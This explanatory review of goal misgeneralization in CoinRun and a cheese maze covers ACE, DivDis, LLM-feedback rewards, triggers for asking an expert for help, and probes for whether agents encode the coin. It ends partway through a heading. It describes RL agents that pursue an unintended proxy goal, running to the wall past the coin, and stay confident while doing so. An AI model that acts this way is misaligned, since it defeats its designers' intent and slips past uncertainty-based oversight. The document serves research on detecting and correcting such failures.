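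An answer gives less information if it is predictable or unreliable. If the coin already seems 90% likely to be the goal, the answer gives 0.47 bits on average. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which makes the answer wrong 5% of the time when there are two options. Such an answer gives at most 0.71 bits. Taking the majority of three independent answers would reduce the error rate to 0.7%, but this doesn't help if everyone misreads the same picture.

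Choosing between the candidate goals does not help if none of them is the intended one, for example if a candidate rewards reaching any round object instead of the coin. The person should therefore be able to answer "neither". Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people could not compare, but here "neither" would be a useful warning that the method needs more candidates.

A tester can also check the chosen candidate on new pictures. If it matches the person's judgement on 30 random pictures of the character touching something, its error rate on such pictures is probably below 10%.

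### Choosing the picture

The picture that a candidate scores highest can be a bad one to show. In this invented example, each candidate estimates the probability that the character has just earned the reward:

| Picture | Coin candidate | Wall candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a coin beside the far wall | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Touching a coin in mid-level | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
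| Touching the far wall, coin left behind | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Standing on bare ground | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Both candidates give the coin beside the wall the highest score, because every rewarded training picture looked like that. If the program shows this picture, the person will approve it whichever goal they have in mind, so the answer rules out neither candidate. Ranking pictures by the difference between the candidates' scores selects the second or third picture instead, and the person's answer to either one shows which goal they meant. DivDis uses this rule, adding up the differences over all pairs of heads.

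Even a picture with a large difference can mislead if the coin and wall are both in view. If the character is touching the wall and the coin is a few pixels away, the person may think the character is about to collect the coin. A short clip would prevent some of these mistakes. Christiano and colleagues would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results in their robot tasks with single frames instead of clips.

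A person can also use an ambiguous picture to choose between candidates if they are shown which part of it each candidate relies on. Lee and colleagues did this for two DivDis heads on images that combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label to a training image, but a heat map showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from that image alone. A heat map could likewise let a person choose from a CoinRun training picture, as long as the method had already produced separate coin and wall candidates.

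### Pursuing both goals without asking

Prudent ACE maximizes the average reward across the two goals. This is reasonable for someone who thinks both goals are equally likely, because the average is then the expected reward. It works best when the agent can achieve both goals in one attempt. In CoinRun, the agent has to reach the wall first to do this, because touching the coin ends the level and reaching the wall does not.

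To illustrate, put the coin 40 steps from the character and the wall 100 steps away in the same direction. Each candidate pays 1 the first time the agent reaches its goal. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the value that Langosco and colleagues used, a reward t steps away is worth 0.999ᵗ now. If q is the chance of getting back to the coin from the wall, the two plans are worth:

- Coin first: ½ × 0.999⁴⁰ = 0.480
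- Wall first, then back: ½ × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + q × ½ × 0.999¹⁶⁰ = 0.452 + 0.426q

Going to the wall first is better if q exceeds about 0.07. An agent that maximized the average perfectly would therefore avoid the coin on its way to the wall, even if it then got back to the coin in only 10% of attempts. It could have collected the coin every time on such a level.

This result depends on the dangers ahead and on the weights. If the agent has only an 80% chance of reaching the wall alive, the wall-first plan is better only if q exceeds 0.35. If the trip to the wall is safe and q is 0.5, the agent should take the coin first only if the coin candidate's weight is above 63%. Rescaling one candidate's rewards has the same effect as changing its weight, so even an equally weighted average depends on how the method scales its outputs.

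The example also shows how much the person's answer is worth. An agent that knows the goal can go straight to it, which is worth ½ × 0.961 + ½ × 0.905 = 0.933 on average. Without the answer, the best plan is worth 0.665 if q is 0.5, and 0.878 if the agent can always get back. Asking adds 0.27 in the first case but only 0.05 in the second. The answer is most valuable when pursuing one goal puts the other out of reach.

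None of this explains prudent ACE's score of 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues do not report the discount for its further training or how often it went to the wall first, but its score is almost exactly halfway between those of the standard agent and the full ACE agent. If further training on the wall candidate left the standard agent's score unchanged, choosing one of the two candidates at random would have done as well on average.

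### How much human effort it saves

The simple baseline is to have a person label some moved-coin levels. The experiment that moved the coin in 2% of training levels had about 2,000 such levels. At five seconds a level, marking the rewarded spot in each would take just under three hours, much longer than giving one answer about one picture.

But in CoinRun, a designer who can answer "the coin" can instead turn on the game's own reward in levels where the coin has been moved. This also takes one human decision, and it gives the agent an exact reward function instead of a learned one. Asking a person therefore saves effort only in tasks without such a built-in reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* leaves to future work a similar case in which the intended goal is unclear on the levels where the goals call for different behavior.

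Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison on their bird pictures. DivDis with four labels from the new conditions beat two simpler methods that used 128. One added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other used them to retrain only the network's last layer. DivDis needed far fewer labels than either, even when the pictures to be labelled were chosen at random.

At three to five seconds per answer, 128 labels take between six and eleven minutes, and four take at most 20 seconds. Ten minutes is little next to the 30 hours of computing needed to train a standard CoinRun agent. The saving would matter more if each answer required an expert or a long investigation. Random selection also lets people label the pictures before the candidates exist.

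Asking only once is risky because the agent may later find situations in which the chosen candidate is wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. Answering a few more questions about the agent's new behaviour, after it has trained on the chosen candidate, would take the person little time.

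### Letting a language model answer

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the person with GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model from OpenAI. They used Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze rather than CoinRun. The cheese was in an upper-right region of size 1 to 10 during training and could be anywhere during testing.

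The researchers paused training after 50 million steps and gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of the mazes and the mouse's routes. When they asked how the agent might fail elsewhere, 80% of the responses identified the confusion between the cheese and its location. They then ran the agent in 158 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, formed 1,800 pairs of routes, and asked GPT-4 Turbo which route in each pair was better. It favoured whichever route came second, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. For the last 25 million steps, on the original training levels, they replaced the game's reward with a reward model trained on these preferences.

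At seven region sizes, the agent then scored higher in testing than one trained throughout on the game's reward, with the largest gain at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, the setting most like standard CoinRun, where the cheese was always in the corner. This is probably because the agent went back to training on levels where the cheese was in the corner, so even a perfect reward model would have rewarded it for going to the corner. ACE avoided this problem by training on moved-coin levels after the choice.

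Nait El Barj and Sautory also found that the language model was better at judging routes than at finding them. Given 100 routes, half of which reached the cheese, it correctly judged whether they did in 77% of cases, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. They see this as promising for supervising agents on tasks that the supervisor cannot do. In this game, however, a few lines of code can check every route without error. The natural baseline would have been a reward model trained on the same 158 attempts with exact labels, but they do not report one.

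Their prompts also stated that the mouse should get to the cheese, so the language model was applying a goal people had already chosen. If the prompt left the goal out, the model would have to guess from what designers usually want. In CoinRun it would probably choose the coin, since players of platform games collect coins, but that would be wrong for a designer who wanted the character to finish the level. A fair test would include both kinds of designer.

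Later work has mostly used such models to teach agents new tasks. *GoalLadder* (2025) notes that rewards learned from the preferences of vision-language models, which take pictures and text, are noisy. *CoRe* (2026) has the model compare videos instead of single frames and drops pairs the model cannot compare. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the learned reward only as guidance towards the goal, so wrong labels do less harm. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have used a language model's answers to choose between goals in CoinRun.

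*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a robotics project, used GPT-4o to infer a person's intention by comparing demonstrations with other behaviour. If someone packed a paintbrush, for example, GPT-4o might infer the intention "pack art supplies" and treat modelling clay as relevant too. Over four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their descriptions. On CoinRun's training levels, though, successful attempts reach both the coin and the wall, so the comparison would not reveal which one mattered.

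In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still asked a person but used a language model to narrow down the questions. Their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a robot arm always keeps a cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, the method treats the distance as unclear and asks for demonstrations that take distance into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the method recovered the intended reward better with these targeted questions than with random ones.

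That method would probably miss the ambiguity in CoinRun. Every successful training attempt ends next to both the coin and the wall, so the final distance to each doesn't vary and both look like deliberate goals. The language model's initial estimate of which features are unclear could still prompt a question, but the demonstrations would not.

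## Letting the agent ask an expert for help during play

A human expert can also help while the agent is playing. The agent keeps whatever goal it learned in training, but hands control to the expert when something looks unfamiliar. In CoinRun, the ideal time to ask for help is when a coin comes into view mid-level, because seeking the coin and going right then start to require different actions.

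In 2024, Trinh and colleagues used moved-coin levels to test whether asking an expert for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization. They believe they were the first to study this. According to a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley institute behind the work, their answer is "mostly yes", but the current methods have "substantial weaknesses". The main weakness is that none of their methods for deciding when to ask clearly beat asking at random.

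### The set-up

The standard agent played 1,000 moved-coin levels under each rule for requesting help, called a trigger. An expert trained on such levels stood in for a human supervisor who knows the best action. At every time step, the trigger calculates a number and compares it with a threshold. If the number is on the wrong side of the threshold, the expert chooses the action for that step, and the standard agent resumes control at the next.

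Each threshold gives an average reward and an ask-for-help rate. Varying the threshold gives each trigger a curve, from the standard agent's score at a rate of 0% to the expert's score at 100%. Comparing single points on two curves can mislead. If the agent gets the coin on 75% of levels with one trigger at a rate of 10%, and on 80% with another at a rate of 40%, the second may score higher only because it asks for help more often. Trinh and colleagues therefore call one trigger better than another if it scores higher at every rate, and suggest the area under the curve as a summary. They did not subtract a penalty for the expert's time from the reward, because the value of that time varies so much between applications.

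### Triggers based on the agent's confidence

The policy network gives each possible action a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The agent samples its action from these probabilities. Trinh and colleagues expected an agent to be more uncertain about its action in an unfamiliar situation, and tested five measures of this uncertainty.

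The table shows the five measures for an invented agent with four actions. On the confident step, its logits are 5, 2, 1 and 0, and it draws the first action. On the uncertain step, the logits are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and it draws the second action.

| Measure | Agent asks if the value is | Confident step | Uncertain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Low | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Highest logit | Low | 5.0 | 2.0 |
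| Probability of the chosen action | Low | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Logit of the chosen action | Low | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Entropy | High | 0.45 bits | 1.80 bits |

Entropy is −Σ p · log₂ p over all the actions, and is highest when they are equally likely. The two measures that use the chosen action also depend on luck. Even on the confident step, the agent has a 7% chance of drawing one of the three unlikely actions, which would make both measures low.

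The thresholds come from the training levels. To set one for the highest probability, the tester runs the standard agent on those levels, records its highest probability at every step, and picks a percentile of the recorded values. For example, if a fifth of the values are below 0.55, the 20th percentile is 0.55. With that threshold, the agent in the table would ask for help on the uncertain step, where its highest probability is 0.46, but not on the confident one.

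This agent is set to ask for help on 20% of steps in the training levels. Trinh and colleagues found that the rate on moved-coin levels was also very close to the chosen percentile. This makes the rate easy to set in advance, but it also suggests that the agent's uncertainty is a poor way to detect the moved coin. If moving the coin had made the agent much less sure of its actions, it would have asked more often than in training. The evidence is inconclusive, because the expert's actions also take the agent to places it would not have reached alone.

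### Triggers based on unfamiliar observations

Trinh and colleagues also tried out-of-distribution detection with Deep SVDD, a method that learns what normal data look like. It trains a network φ to map observations from the training levels to points as close as possible to a centre c. A new observation x gets the anomaly score

score(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

which is its squared distance from the centre. Observations unlike those in training should land further out. If 95% of the training observations score below 4, a tester could set the threshold at 4, and the agent would ask for help about a picture that scores 9. Here a higher percentile means fewer requests.

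One version of the detector used the image itself, and the other used the latent representation from the penultimate layer of the standard agent's network. Both were meant to give a high score as soon as a coin appeared in the middle of a level, which never happens in training.

### No trigger clearly beat random asking

The agent did better with every trigger than it did without help, even when it rarely asked. The five confidence measures did not differ significantly from one another. Deep SVDD did slightly better than the confidence measures when it used images, and clearly better when it used latent representations.

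The most important baseline is an agent that asks the expert for help with a fixed probability at every step, whatever it sees. This random rule significantly outperformed the confidence triggers and did about as well as Deep SVDD. It must have matched mainly the latent version of Deep SVDD, since the picture version only just beat the confidence triggers.

Comparing a trigger with the random rule shows how much of the trigger's gain comes simply from using the expert, which in this experiment was the entire gain.

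Trinh and colleagues present these results as curves and give no scores in their text, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. Some of the small differences may be due to chance. With success rates near 80% and 1,000 separate levels for each method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. This casts doubt on the slight advantage of Deep SVDD on pictures over the confidence triggers, but random asking and the latent version had larger advantages.

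### Requests at the wall

The agents' behaviour helps explain the order. With the confidence triggers, the standard agent usually ran past a coin in mid-level without asking for help, then asked repeatedly once it reached the right-hand wall. One interpretation from Trinh and colleagues is that the agent realizes there that the level is not ending with a reward as it should. A more modest explanation is that the agent has had little practice at the wall without a coin, because training levels end when it reaches the coin there.

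By that point the agent has already made the mistake. In CoinRun it can still go back, but the one-step handover makes this difficult. Suppose the coin is 60 steps behind the agent, the expert always moves left, and the standard agent always moves right. If the agent asks on a share a of the steps, its average progress towards the coin is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

steps to the left per time step. At a rate of 50% it makes no progress on average, and at 80% the trip takes about 100 steps. The rate may also fall on the way, because a few steps from the wall the level looks normal again, and a confident agent stops asking and runs back to the right.

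Before the coin, the expert and the standard agent mostly go the same way. The expert only has to change a few actions near the coin, such as one jump. If the coin is within reach for 10 steps and the agent asks at random on 20% of steps, the expert has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of controlling at least one of them. A trigger that fires mostly at the wall gives the expert much less influence near the coin. Trinh and colleagues similarly suspect that random asking works because it spreads the requests over the beginning and middle of the level.

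Deep SVDD on latent representations also asked for help throughout the level, but its requests showed no correlation with the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the confidence triggers therefore seems to come from asking earlier, not from recognizing what had changed. Policies trained on the test levels to decide when to ask did much better than any of these methods, so there was room for a better trigger.

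### Handing over for the rest of the level

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, who worked on the 2024 study, describes a follow-up experiment that changed the handover so that the expert keeps control until the level ends. The experiment also covered the cheese maze, but his graph shows only CoinRun. The full paper, by Czempin and others, was under submission when he wrote the agenda and does not appear to be public as of October 2026, so the findings reported here come from his summary.

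Two simple rules for when to ask for help did best. Under the first, the agent asks when its highest action probability falls below a threshold, as in the 2024 experiment. Under the second, which Plaut calls "Heuristic", the agent asks with the same small probability q at every step. Deep SVDD and a detector based on ensemble disagreement did not beat a baseline that randomly chooses, at the start of each level, whether the expert plays the whole level.

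Plaut explains the success of the heuristic as the agent having worked on a level for a while without solving it, and so probably needing help. But the rule contains no clock. Time matters only because a longer attempt gives the agent more chances to ask. The probability that it has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

If q is 0.002, this is 18% after 100 steps and 86% after 1,000.

An invented example shows why that is useful. Suppose the standard agent gets the coin within 100 steps on 80% of levels and stands at the wall until the 1,000-step limit on the other 20%, and that the expert always gets the coin once it takes over. With q at 0.002, the agent hands over 18% of the levels it would have solved and 86% of those it would have failed. The expert therefore takes over on about 32% of levels, and the success rate rises to 97%. Choosing at random at the start of each level would hand over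 32% of both kinds, and the success rate would reach only 86%.

A rule based on the number of steps elapsed could do better still. In this example, an agent that asked for help at step 300 would call the expert only on the 20% of levels it was failing, and would get every coin. Any more elaborate trigger should also have to beat this rule, because the rule takes one line of code and requires no knowledge of the test levels.

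The heuristic is also nearly the same rule as the 2024 random baseline. Both ask with a fixed probability at each step, and they differ mainly in how long the expert stays in control. The follow-up uses the term random asking for a weaker rule, which decides before the level begins. The rule that did so well in 2024 is therefore again among the best, although a reader who compares the two studies by method name might conclude that random asking had lost its advantage.

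The longer handover probably also explains why the highest-probability trigger went from worse than asking at random to one of the two best methods. If it still fires mostly at the wall, it mainly calls the expert on levels where the standard agent has missed the coin. Those calls were of limited use when the expert controlled only one step at a time, but an expert that keeps control can walk back to the coin. Deep SVDD may lack this advantage because its score depends on things that have little to do with failure, such as an unusual background.

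The graph's vertical scale runs from 8.2 to 9.6, out of a possible 10 for getting the coin. The standard agent must therefore have got the coin on roughly 80% of these levels without help, so any trigger could improve on it by about 15 percentage points at most. Armstrong and colleagues measured a far lower rate, 59%, for their standard agent, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

### When the wrong goal does damage

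Plaut points out that the heuristic works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. The agent loses time, but the expert can still collect the coin. He suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal.

In the invented example, if the standard agent dies at the wall after 100 steps, its failures don't last longer than its successes. The heuristic then hands 18% of each kind of level to the expert, and the success rate is 83.6%, the same as choosing that many levels at random at the start. The clock set to step 300 would never call the expert, and a trigger that fires at the wall would call it too late.

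A trigger would then have to react to the coin itself, which is hard because the change is small. A 5-by-5-pixel coin would cover 0.6% of the image, while a new background might change most of it. Trinh and colleagues suggest this as a reason Deep SVDD did poorly on images. Plaut likewise thinks that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually use to test out-of-distribution detection.

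Plaut and others have proved that an agent that follows an ordinary learning algorithm, and asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has met, can do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run. The share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero, and the result holds even if a single mistake could do permanent damage. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly.

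That last assumption is demanding in CoinRun. Measured in pixels, a level with the coin in the middle may be closer to a training level than two training levels are to each other. The guarantee would help only with a distance measure that puts levels with moved coins far from all training levels and levels with new backgrounds close to them. To choose that measure, a designer would have to know which differences matter for the goal, which is much of what the detector was meant to identify.

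### Triggers in other environments

A trigger that fails in CoinRun might work elsewhere. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a public benchmark for testing this, with simulated experts and ready-made versions of common methods. YRC stands for yielding and requesting control.

In the preprint version, Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments (three grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and five robot-arm tasks). They subtracted α · R̄ from the agent's reward for each step the expert took, where α is a number from 0 to 1 and R̄ is the average reward the expert earns per step when it plays alone. If the expert earns 9 points in 90 steps, R̄ is 0.1. An agent that asks for help on 40 steps then loses 2 points when α is 0.5, and an agent that always asks ends up with about zero when α is 1. Each method's final score combines its results over six values of α,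 since users will value an expert's time differently.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with the probability tuned on simulated tests, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them, which surprised Danesh and colleagues. Triggers based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but the researchers left Deep SVDD at its default settings, so tuning it might narrow the gap.

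Simple triggers for asking for help came close to the best achievable score in three environments. In one, a grid world with lava, the agent was confident on ordinary squares and uncertain at the lava's edge. In another, a climbing game, the trigger distinguished familiar obstacles from new kinds of gap. Confidence is a useful signal there because the agent is uncertain in exactly the situations it lacks the skill to handle. An agent that runs past the coin stays confident, because running right was the correct action throughout its training.

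CoinRun is one of the 19 environments, but the version used doesn't test whether the agent learned the wrong goal. The agent trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones, and the preprint mentions no change to the coin's position. Adding levels with a moved coin should take little work, because the benchmark already uses the modified Procgen code that contains them.

The benchmark's CoinRun results do show that choosing a threshold is itself a problem. Danesh and colleagues normally pick each method's threshold in a simulated test on training levels. Picking it by true test performance instead made little difference in most environments, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. A curve over all thresholds, like those of Trinh and colleagues, does not require choosing one. Anyone who deploys the agent does have to choose, and may choose badly even if the curve looks good.

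### An expert that already knows the answer

A designer who can train such an expert has rewards on levels where the coin has been moved. The designer could use those rewards to train the agent itself, or discard the standard agent and let the expert play. Using this expert's help to fix goal misgeneralization in CoinRun therefore assumes that most of the problem is already solved.

The defence is that the expert represents a person whose time is scarce. Plaut gives the examples of a doctor who supervises several surgical robots and a backup driver in a self-driving car. Both know the intended goal without any training on test levels, but they cannot watch every step, so a good trigger would be valuable. The objection also barely affects the comparison between triggers, since all of them call the same expert.

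The simulated expert may not represent a person well. It answers at once, never misjudges a jump, and can take over for a single time step, which no human player could do. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that simulated experts may lack the variability and biases of people, and that the burden of a request can vary with the circumstances. Handing over for the rest of the level is more realistic, but each request then takes more of the expert's time.

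Some of the coins the expert adds may also come from its skill at avoiding deaths. As with ACE, a control rewarded for reaching the right-hand end would help. Here, the control would be a second expert trained on the same levels for as long. If asking the second expert also raised the score, that much of the gain would be due to skill.

The agents in these experiments learn nothing from the help they receive, so even a perfect stand-in for a person would have to keep helping. With an ask-for-help rate of 10% and levels of 250 steps, the expert supplies 25 actions per level, or 25,000 for every 1,000 levels. ACE used one human answer, though it also needed further training on moved-coin levels. Both Trinh and colleagues and Plaut propose that the agent should learn from the expert's actions. If a few of these taught it to go for the coin, it could ask for help less often over time.

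## Whether the agent's network registers the coin

Trinh and colleagues found that none of the practical triggers they tested for requesting help fired more often when a coin appeared in mid-level. They suggest that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. If so, a trigger that relies on the network's internal state cannot detect the coin, however it is tuned.

If the agent's network produces the same latent representation for a picture with a coin and a copy with the coin erased, then everything calculated from that representation is also the same for both pictures, including the action probabilities and any anomaly score.

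The two representations will probably differ at least slightly, since changing a network's input nearly always changes its activations. The difference matters only if it is large enough to stand out from the ordinary variation between pictures.

### What the critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues first compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

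Responding to the end of the level helps the critic predict reward. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a reward of 10 is worth 8.2 when it is 200 steps away and 9.9 when it is 10 steps away. The end wall indicates that the reward is close, and on training levels the coin beside it adds almost no further information.

The comparison uses averages, however. If the coin raised the estimate in some pictures and lowered it in others, the effects could cancel out.

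Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, averaged over the colour channels and blurred. They used only the size of the gradient because its sign was often hard to interpret. The coin, enemies and saws stood out occasionally, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The researchers concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

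### Running through the wall

The actor could have learned either to move right or to go to the wall. These goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the wall is solid, so Langosco and colleagues made it permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%.

The critic's estimates did not match this behaviour. In a typical episode, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. An agent that maximised this estimate would have stopped there or come back. But the trained actor chooses its actions without using the critic's estimates, so the two may not match on new levels.

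Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned "move right" and the critic learned "move to the wall", and attribute the difference to different inductive biases. Their tasks also differ, since the critic has to estimate how close the reward is, while the actor only has to choose the next action, which is nearly always to go right. No training level shows what lies beyond the wall, so the actor is never penalized for continuing.

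The actor and critic share one convolutional network, and each has its own layers on top. The critic's estimates depend on the end of the level, so the shared network must carry information about it, yet the actor runs straight through the wall. An actor can therefore fail to use information that the shared network encodes, which matters for the question about the coin.

### Policies trained to ask on the test levels

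The main evidence that the network does not represent the coin comes from the two policies that Trinh and colleagues trained with PPO on moved-coin levels to decide when to call the expert. One sees the game's picture, and the other sees only the standard agent's latent representation. Both easily beat the practical triggers, but they asked for help in different situations:

| What the policy sees | Ask-for-help rate with the coin present | Ask-for-help rate with the coin absent |
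|---|---|---|
| Game picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| Latent representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the picture had clearly learned to call the expert when a coin appeared in mid-level. The policy that saw the latent representation tended to call the expert near ledges, where the expert could decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so calling there was a good strategy even for a policy that could not detect coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's representations "do not capture the coin's existence".

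That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment tests it only indirectly. The policy earned its reward when the combined agents got the coin, not for detecting the coin. Once asking near ledges worked well, training put little pressure on the policy to learn to read a faint coin signal too. It might therefore have missed information that a method trained to detect the coin would have found.

The latent policy's two rates also don't show that its input lacks information about the coin. If its requests were unrelated to the coin and to everything that varies with the coin, the two rates would be about the same, but it asked less than half as often when the coin was present. This is a little surprising for a policy that asks near ledges, since coins are often on them, although most ledges on the way may have no coin nearby. The difference could come from the coin itself or from its surroundings.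 Erasing the coin from each picture and rerunning the policy would distinguish the two.

Trinh and colleagues conclude more broadly that PPO fails to capture elements of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward. But PPO also trained the expert and the policy that requests help when a coin is visible, so it can produce networks that detect coins. If the standard agent's network doesn't register the coin, that is probably because its training levels never required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

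### Encoding the coin and using it

Researchers use the word "representation" in several senses. *Use and usability* (2026) compares these senses across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and uses "internal state" as a neutral term instead of choosing one definition. For CoinRun, two narrower terms are enough. A layer encodes the coin if its activations can be used to tell whether a coin is in the picture. The agent uses the coin if that information changes its actions.

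An agent that uses the coin must encode it, because the picture affects the actor's output only through the layers in between. So if the standard agent misgeneralized less often than the invisible-coin baseline because it could see the coin, some information about the coin must have reached the actor's last layer, at least on some levels. However, an agent may also encode the coin without using it.

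### Testing for the coin with a probe

A linear probe tests encoding directly. It is a simple classifier trained to predict something about the input from a network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applied such probes to an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, describes a probe that calculates one score per class:

l_k = w_k · g

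Here g is the vector of activations and w_k is a learned vector for class k. A probe for the coin would have two classes, "coin in view" and "no coin in view". The tester would freeze the standard agent, record its activations on labelled pictures, train the probe on some levels and test it on others.

On training levels, the coin and the end wall appear together, so a probe that detects only the wall would seem to detect the coin very well. The test set should therefore contain equal numbers of four kinds of picture: coin and wall, coin alone, wall alone, and neither. On this set, a probe that detects only the wall scores 50%, while one that detects the coin can approach 100%.

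A good baseline is the same probe on an untrained network with random weights, because random filters preserve a lot of information about a picture. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) offers some support for doubts about PPO here. It found that linear probes on the features of PPO agents trained for 50 million frames did poorly compared with the study's baselines, but it described this as a first attempt that needed more thorough investigation.

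A failed linear probe would not prove that the network doesn't register the coin, either. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) tested probes on neural networks that simulate video games. In one layer of a simulator called DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, which is worse than always guessing the average. A small nonlinear network reached 0.91 on the same layer, so the layer did contain the ball's position, but not in a form that a linear probe could recover.

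Anomaly scores can miss information that a linear probe would find. Suppose a layer has 256 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a coin shifts one of them by 3. A probe that reads this activation can tell whether a picture contains a coin about 93% of the time. A simple anomaly score, the squared distance from the average, has a standard deviation of about 23 on ordinary pictures, and the coin raises it by only 9 on average. Even with the best threshold, this score would classify less than 60% of pictures correctly. Deep SVDD learns its own measure of distance, so these numbers don't apply to it exactly, but its failure to flag coins is similarly weak evidence that the latent representation lacks information about them.

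### Testing for use by editing activations

A successful probe shows that someone could read the coin from the layer, not that the agent does so. To test use, an experimenter changes the activations and watches the agent's actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a suitable procedure. After training a linear probe with weights p, the researchers edited the activations h so that the probe's output p · h rose to a chosen value α. The smallest edit that does this is

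h′ = h + (α − p · h) · p / ‖p‖²

They then counted how often the agent's action changed as the edit predicted.

In CoinRun, the experiment would need a probe for the coin's position, since "coin in view" doesn't predict any particular action. With a probe for "coin to the left", the tester could edit the network's activations to raise the probe's output on pictures that contain no coin, then count how often the agent turns back. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how often the agent turns back after any disturbance.

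| Result | Likely meaning | Consequence for a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and nonlinear probes do no better than chance | The layer has lost the coin | Read an earlier layer or the picture |
| Only the nonlinear probe works | The layer encodes the coin in a complicated form | Use a nonlinear detector |
| The linear probe works, but edits don't change actions as predicted | The layer encodes the coin, and the agent probably doesn't use it | Read the coin direction directly |
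| The linear probe works, and edits change actions as predicted | The agent uses the coin to some extent | Read the coin direction, and check when the agent follows it |

The third result is less certain than the fourth, because the network may store the same information in several places. Editing one copy could leave the agent's behaviour unchanged even if the agent uses the others.

### A coin detector in another CoinRun agent

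As of October 2026, no published work appears to have run both tests for the coin on an agent that ignores moved coins. The closest study of a CoinRun network is *Understanding RL Vision* by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They trained an agent with PPO on the original game, where the coin is at the end of every level, and looked for meaningful features in its five convolutional layers.

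A feature in the network's third layer responds strongly to coins. Researchers found it by collecting activations from a few thousand pictures, breaking them into a small number of recurring patterns, and looking at the image patches that activated each pattern most. The feature also responds to a marker in the corner of the picture that shows the character moving right at full speed.

The critic seemed to use this feature. At one point, its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, so we can't tell from this mistake whether a coin in the open would have the same effect. Hilton and colleagues also warn that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, so their separate contributions are hard to determine. If the estimate should rise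 by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

For two kinds of hazard, they went further and tested use. They edited the network's weights to remove the direction v that corresponded to a feature, by multiplying the activations by

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

before they reached the next layer. Removing the saw feature raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. When they instead made the saws invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways to detect saws.

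They did not do this for coins. On the original levels, the edit would probably have shown little, since an agent that can't detect the coin still reaches it by running right. It would be more informative on moved-coin levels, where a drop in coins collected would mean the agent had been using the feature.

The researchers who devised the moved-coin test tried this published agent on their own levels. Like their agents, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. A CoinRun network can therefore contain a coin detector and still produce an agent that doesn't seek coins. However, when the researchers applied the same tools to play on moved-coin levels, no feature isolated the coin, and several responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground. The network may depend on coins' usual surroundings to detect them.

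This network differs from the ones that Langosco and colleagues trained. It was trained for about 2 billion steps instead of 200 million, and its input images include squares that show the character's speed. It also has fewer convolutional layers than the usual design, which concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several. The coin might therefore be harder to find in a standard agent's network, even if that network registers it.

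The number of training levels also affects how many of a network's features people can interpret. Hilton and colleagues had two researchers judge the features of several networks. On average, they judged about 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and about 84% in networks trained on 100,000. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later compared five kinds of CoinRun agent using similar visual tools, but those agents trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, so its results are a poor guide to an agent that has learned to play new levels.

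### Cheese in the middle of a maze network

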